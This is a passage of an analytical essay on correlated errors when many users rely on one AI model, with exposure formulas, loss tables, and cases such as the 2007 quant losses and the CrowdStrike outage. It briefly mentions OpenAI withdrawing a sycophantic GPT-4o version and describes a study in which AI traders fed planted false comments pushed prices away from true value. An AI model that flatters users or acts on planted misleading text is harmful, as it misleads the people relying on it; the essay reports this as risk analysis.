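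Agents that act on their own are another gap. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which are always on and act without being prompted. Mediasat reports that they can watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites and, with permission, sign in to accounts. A user who hands her correspondence to an agent may send fewer messages, so a count based on messages could fall even as the model makes more choices for her. If five million people each let an agent take one important action a day without checking it, those actions alone would exceed the central estimate.

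OpenAI requires users to confirm every payment a dot makes. This keeps a human check on purchases only if people read what they confirm, and it doesn't catch what the agent leaves out, such as an appointment letter it never flags.

For both institutions and agents, counting the cases that each setting governs makes more sense than counting messages. A regulator could ask large organisations which model they use, how many cases it decides each day and how many of those a person reviews. That would be much easier than finding out what a billion people did after a chat.

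### From a count to exposure

A fault does harm for as long as it lasts. The number of decisions exposed to it is

exposure = decisions per day × share touched by the fault × days until somebody finds and fixes it

Suppose an update leads one model version to give wrong advice about combining two common medicines. Take the central estimate of 1.3 million consequential decisions a day, using the definition under which a mistake costs at least a day. Assume that the fault touches one in 1,000 of them and that OpenAI needs 30 days to find and repair it. The exposure is

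1,300,000 × 0.001 × 30 = 39,000 decisions

With the low and high estimates, the number of wrong decisions would be about 600 and 800,000, respectively. This assumes that people rely on wrong advice as readily as on other advice, so the numbers would be lower if people can tell when advice is wrong. Many wrong decisions do no harm, so these are not estimates of injuries.

The time until repair matters as much as how widespread the fault is. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after about four days because its behaviour was so noticeable. A fault that affects one decision in 100 for four days exposes 52,000 decisions, not many more than the much narrower mistake about medicines. If that mistake went unnoticed for a year, it would expose about 470,000. Mistakes that models learned from their training data may last longer still, because no sudden change draws attention to them and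 another model used as a check may give the same wrong answer.

A gradual release limits how many decisions are exposed to a fault while the company looks for it. If OpenAI had given the update to 5% of users for the first 30 days and found the fault in that time, about 2,000 decisions would have been exposed instead of 39,000. But a fault that affects one decision in 1,000 would be harder to notice among 5% of users, so the company would have to test for it rather than wait for complaints.

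Institutions also differ from individuals in how well they can recover from a model's errors. An insurer with good records can reopen the claims that a faulty model decided, whereas someone who took the wrong medicine can't undo it. But an organisation that keeps using an older version of the model may not get the provider's fix when it is released, and it stays exposed until someone there notices.

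## How large could the losses from shared mistakes be?

The same number of mistakes can do more harm if they happen all at once, so the loss doesn't depend only on the number of exposed decisions. If each mistake does a fixed amount of harm regardless of what else goes wrong, correlation doesn't change the expected total.

Suppose people make a million decisions a day with a model's help, and each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 10,000 a day, and if each error costs $100, the expected loss is $1 million a day. Correlation between the errors doesn't change either figure, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are independent. An adviser that lowers the error rate therefore lowers the expected loss, as in the earlier example of the farmers and their fertiliser.

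Correlation changes how far the total strays from its average. If we score decisions like the two reviewers' work earlier, 1 for wrong and 0 for right, then for n decisions with an error rate e

variance of total errors = n·e(1−e)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]

For the million decisions, the standard deviation is about 100 if errors are independent. A correlation (ρ) of only 0.0001 raises it to about 1,000, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 31,500.

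Here ρ is the correlation between mistakes in two different decisions on the same day, which may both go wrong because of one faulty update. The correlations reported earlier compare different models on the same question, so they aren't estimates of this ρ, and the value of 0.1 is only an illustration.

### When bunched mistakes cost more

A standard deviation of 31,500 around a mean of 10,000 implies that some days have far more than 10,000 errors, since the number of errors can't fall below zero. But ρ doesn't determine how bad those days are. The last two rows of the table both have a ρ of 0.1, but in the middle row all the decisions occasionally fail at once, as in the common-shock model. In the last row, about 11% of decisions fail on one day in 11.

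Suppose hospitals, insurers and courts can together correct 20,000 errors a day, and the rest do lasting harm. The last two columns show how many errors would go uncorrected on an average day with that capacity and with ten times as much.

| Pattern of errors | Ordinary day | Bad day | Average excess over 20,000 | Average excess over 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 10,000 | none | 0 | 0 |
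| Everything fails one day in 991 | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 990 | 810 |
| Partial failure one day in 11 | 0 | 109,000 | 8,200 | 0 |

All three patterns produce 10,000 errors a day on average, but when errors are independent, the institutions practically never reach their limit. Frequent partial failures do about eight times as much lasting harm as rare total ones at the smaller capacity, but no lasting harm at the larger one. An institution therefore needs to know both how strongly errors correlate and how large a shared failure could get.

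Past experience may not reveal this. If everything fails on one day in 991, there is a 69% chance that a year will pass without such a day. In such a year the system produces 9,000 errors a day, 10% fewer than the system with independent errors, so it looks safer.

Harm can also rise faster than the number of errors even when there is no sharp limit. If harm is proportional to the square of the daily total, the expected harm is about 11 times as large at ρ = 0.1 as with independent errors. For an insurer that pays $100 for each error, reserves of $1.03 million will almost always cover a day of independent errors, but a partial failure costs $10.9 million.

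Failures may also trigger one another, for instance when one investor's forced sale lowers the value of what others hold. If everybody relies on the same adviser, there may be no unaffected group whose better results would show that something is wrong.

### AI traders in a simulated market

Failures can compound in financial markets because each trader's orders move the price that the others see. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using language models as traders.

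They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remainder was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Averaging over any number of such models could cut the variance of this remainder by only about half, because the correlation sets a floor, as it does for a correlated crowd.

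This evidence is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent pieces of evidence. Ross and colleagues also found no significant difference between pairs from the same company and other pairs, but only three pairs shared a company. The remainder isn't necessarily made up of mistakes, because the scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' views, and the models may have had good reasons to respond to those in the same way.

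Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The true value jumped from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. Some traders used a language model, and the rest traded at random. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value when more traders used a language model. When the information is accurate, acting alike helps because everybody pushes the price toward the true value.

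In another set of runs, every AI trader read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When the value rose to 120, a trader who believed this would estimate it at 96 or less and sell at 100 instead of buying. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time.

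"Riskier" in this research means that the price strays further from the true value or swings more. The simulation doesn't measure bankruptcies or harm outside the market. It also doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because the AI traders in each run used the same model and read comments from the same pool. To isolate it, Ross and colleagues would have had to give each trader different false comments, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and check how much of the damage disappeared. They tested each condition only three to five times. A real market would also include people who profit by betting against an obviously wrong price.

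### Losing the ability to do without AI

The damage from a shared fault also depends on how well people can manage without the adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a financial market that includes both this ability and the feedback between traders.

Suppose a mistake that all the AI systems share pushes a price down by 1. The lower price makes it harder for the company to borrow, so its true value falls a little too. The AI systems learn from the new data and become more pessimistic, which pushes the price down by a further r. The next round adds r², and the total is

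1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1−r)

The fraction r grows with the share of investors who use AI, the similarity of their AI systems and the strength of the feedback from prices to real values. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes the worst pricing errors 18–54% larger than they would be without AI. If prices had no effect on real values, r would be zero and AI would not amplify these errors, however similar the systems were.

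In the model, dependence on AI is hard to reverse because people's own judgement gets worse as they rely on AI. At the rate used in the simulations, the variance of an investor's own errors would double in 35 periods if she relied on AI completely. Fund managers also feel pressure to do what their peers do, since a manager who departs from the consensus and loses money may be dismissed. Once this pressure passes a tipping point, most of them switch to AI. The pressure then has to fall below that point before they switch back, because their own judgement has got worse. In simulations, the switch to AI took about eight years and the switch back took more than 15.

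In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, described earlier, people lose shared general knowledge. Here each investor loses a private skill, which retraining could restore without rebuilding a whole field. Either loss would make a shared fault more harmful, because fewer people could take over while somebody repaired it.

None of these figures is an observed loss. Meng and Chen calculate the 18–54% range from rough estimates of the model's inputs and say that its size depends on them. For example, their estimate of the feedback from prices may partly reflect investors learning sensibly from new information. In a simulation that began with 10% of investors using AI, the share rose to only about 40%, well short of 100%.

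They do have real data on investors' holdings, from reports to the US securities regulator. The similarity of large investors' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The rise is small, and the growth of index funds or of a few giant technology companies could also have contributed. It doesn't show that AI caused the change or that anyone lost a skill.

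### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Hedge funds (private investment funds) with similar trading models had already lost money together in August 2007. They used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

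The funds kept their positions secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) applied a simple strategy to actual share prices. The strategy was to buy shares each day that had done badly the day before and bet against those that had done well. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.92% on the 10th. Many funds borrowed heavily to enlarge their bets. A fund following this strategy with positions worth eight times its capital would have lost more than a quarter of that capital in three days. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on the first two of those days.

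Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds held similar positions because they had used similar methods and the same historical data, so the sales reduced the value of their holdings too. Many then sold to limit their risk, which deepened the losses. In a follow-up also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) add that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell shares seem to have begun withdrawing money from the market on 8 August. They stress that all their evidence is indirect.

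Each fund spread its money over hundreds of shares and could reasonably consider itself diversified, but the funds as a group were not diversified, because they had reached similar conclusions from similar data. Shared AI advice could create the same danger among banks, and a bank that checks only its own AI system could overlook it.

The strategies hadn't necessarily failed, though. A fund that followed the simple strategy all week with the same borrowing would have lost only about 2–6%, depending on how it adjusted its positions each day. Most of the damage came from having to sell at the same time as everybody else. A million people who take the same bad medical advice don't make one another's illness worse in this way, unless they overwhelm the hospitals. Some of what the funds lost went to whoever bought their shares cheaply, so the funds' losses overstate the cost to society.

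### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A software failure on 19 July 2024 gives a better idea of how far one faulty update can reach. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent an update to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the program expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. This caused the program to try to read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed the computers.

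Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). It still halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. The share of users affected is therefore a poor guide to the harm if those users run services that many others depend on.

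CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures include computers that never crashed, so recovery among the affected computers was probably slower.

Repairs took time partly because the recommended fix had to be made by hand on each computer unless a customer could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Suppose a company has 10,000 crashed computers, each repair takes 15 minutes and 50 technicians are available. Fixing them all would take 50 hours of non-stop work. If the same 10,000 crashes were spread evenly over a year, there would be about 27 a day, and one technician could fix each day's crashes in about seven hours. The total work is the same in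 both cases, but the simultaneous crashes shut the company down for days.

An update to a widely used AI model could spread a fault as suddenly as the CrowdStrike update did. But a wrong answer about a medicine is harder to notice than a crashed computer, because it looks much like a right one. The CrowdStrike failure is therefore a closer precedent for an AI service that stops working than for one that gives bad advice.

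Recovery would also differ, because a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can restore an earlier version without visiting anyone's computer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This stops new errors, but somebody still has to find the patients, borrowers or defendants whose cases the faulty version already influenced.

### Finding and repairing a shared fault

A shared fault can take much less work to find than many separate ones. Suppose a model makes a particular kind of mistake in 1% of cases. An auditor who checks 500 of its decisions has a 99.3% chance of seeing an example, and a single repair may then protect everyone. If 1,000 doctors each have a different bad habit that affects 1% of their cases, the auditor needs to check 500 decisions per doctor, or 500,000 in total, to have the same chance of catching each habit. Fixing the habits would then mean up to 1,000 separate attempts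 to change how a doctor works. In practice, many of these habits would probably go unnoticed for the doctor's whole career.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that when all firms use one ranking to hire, an investigator can trace a rejection directly to it. With many rankings, the result also depends on how they interact and on which firm hires first. They warn against relying on the analogy with farming, where planting a single crop increases the risk of losing the whole harvest. A developer can sometimes correct every copy of a model more or less overnight, which a farmer can't do with a diseased crop.

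The auditor still has to know which decisions were wrong. A large sample won't help if she checks the decisions with another AI model that makes the same mistake. Comparisons between institutions can fail for the same reason. If one hospital's dosing advice is faulty and another's is sound, a difference in their patients' recovery may expose the fault, but their results will look alike if both follow the same faulty advice.

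If a fault has been there from the start, nobody can compare results before and after it appeared. An institution could instead have people decide a small random share of cases without the model and compare the results. With a million cases a day, a 2% sample would be 20,000 cases, enough to show clearly that the model's error rate was 2% and people's was 1%, if someone eventually learned which decisions were right. This would also keep some people in practice, which matters if Meng and Chen are right about lost skill.

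### Fewer shared mistakes or more scattered ones?

Suppose people working independently make 10,000 errors a day. A shared model would halve the average to 5,000, but it would make all its errors on one day in 20, with 100,000 on that day. As before, institutions can correct 20,000 errors a day. An error costs $100 if they correct it promptly and $1,000 if they don't.

| How losses arise | Scattered errors, average cost per day | Shared errors, average cost per day |
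|---|---|---|
| Every error costs $100 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Errors beyond capacity cost $1,000 | $1.0 million | $4.1 million |
| The same, and nobody finds half the scattered errors | $5.5 million | $4.1 million |

If losses add up, the shared model's errors cost half as much as scattered errors. If the capacity to correct errors is limited, they cost about four times as much, because 80,000 errors go uncorrected on each bad day. The shared model would still be cheaper if an uncorrected error cost less than $225.

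The last row adds the advantage of easier detection. It assumes that institutions never find half of the scattered errors, so those errors go uncorrected and now cost $1,000 each. The shared model becomes cheaper once more than about a third of scattered errors go unfound.

That result depends on somebody repairing each shared fault within a day. If repairs take two days and new faults appear just as often, the shared model's average cost doubles to $8.2 million a day, and the scattered errors are once again cheaper, even though nobody finds half of them.
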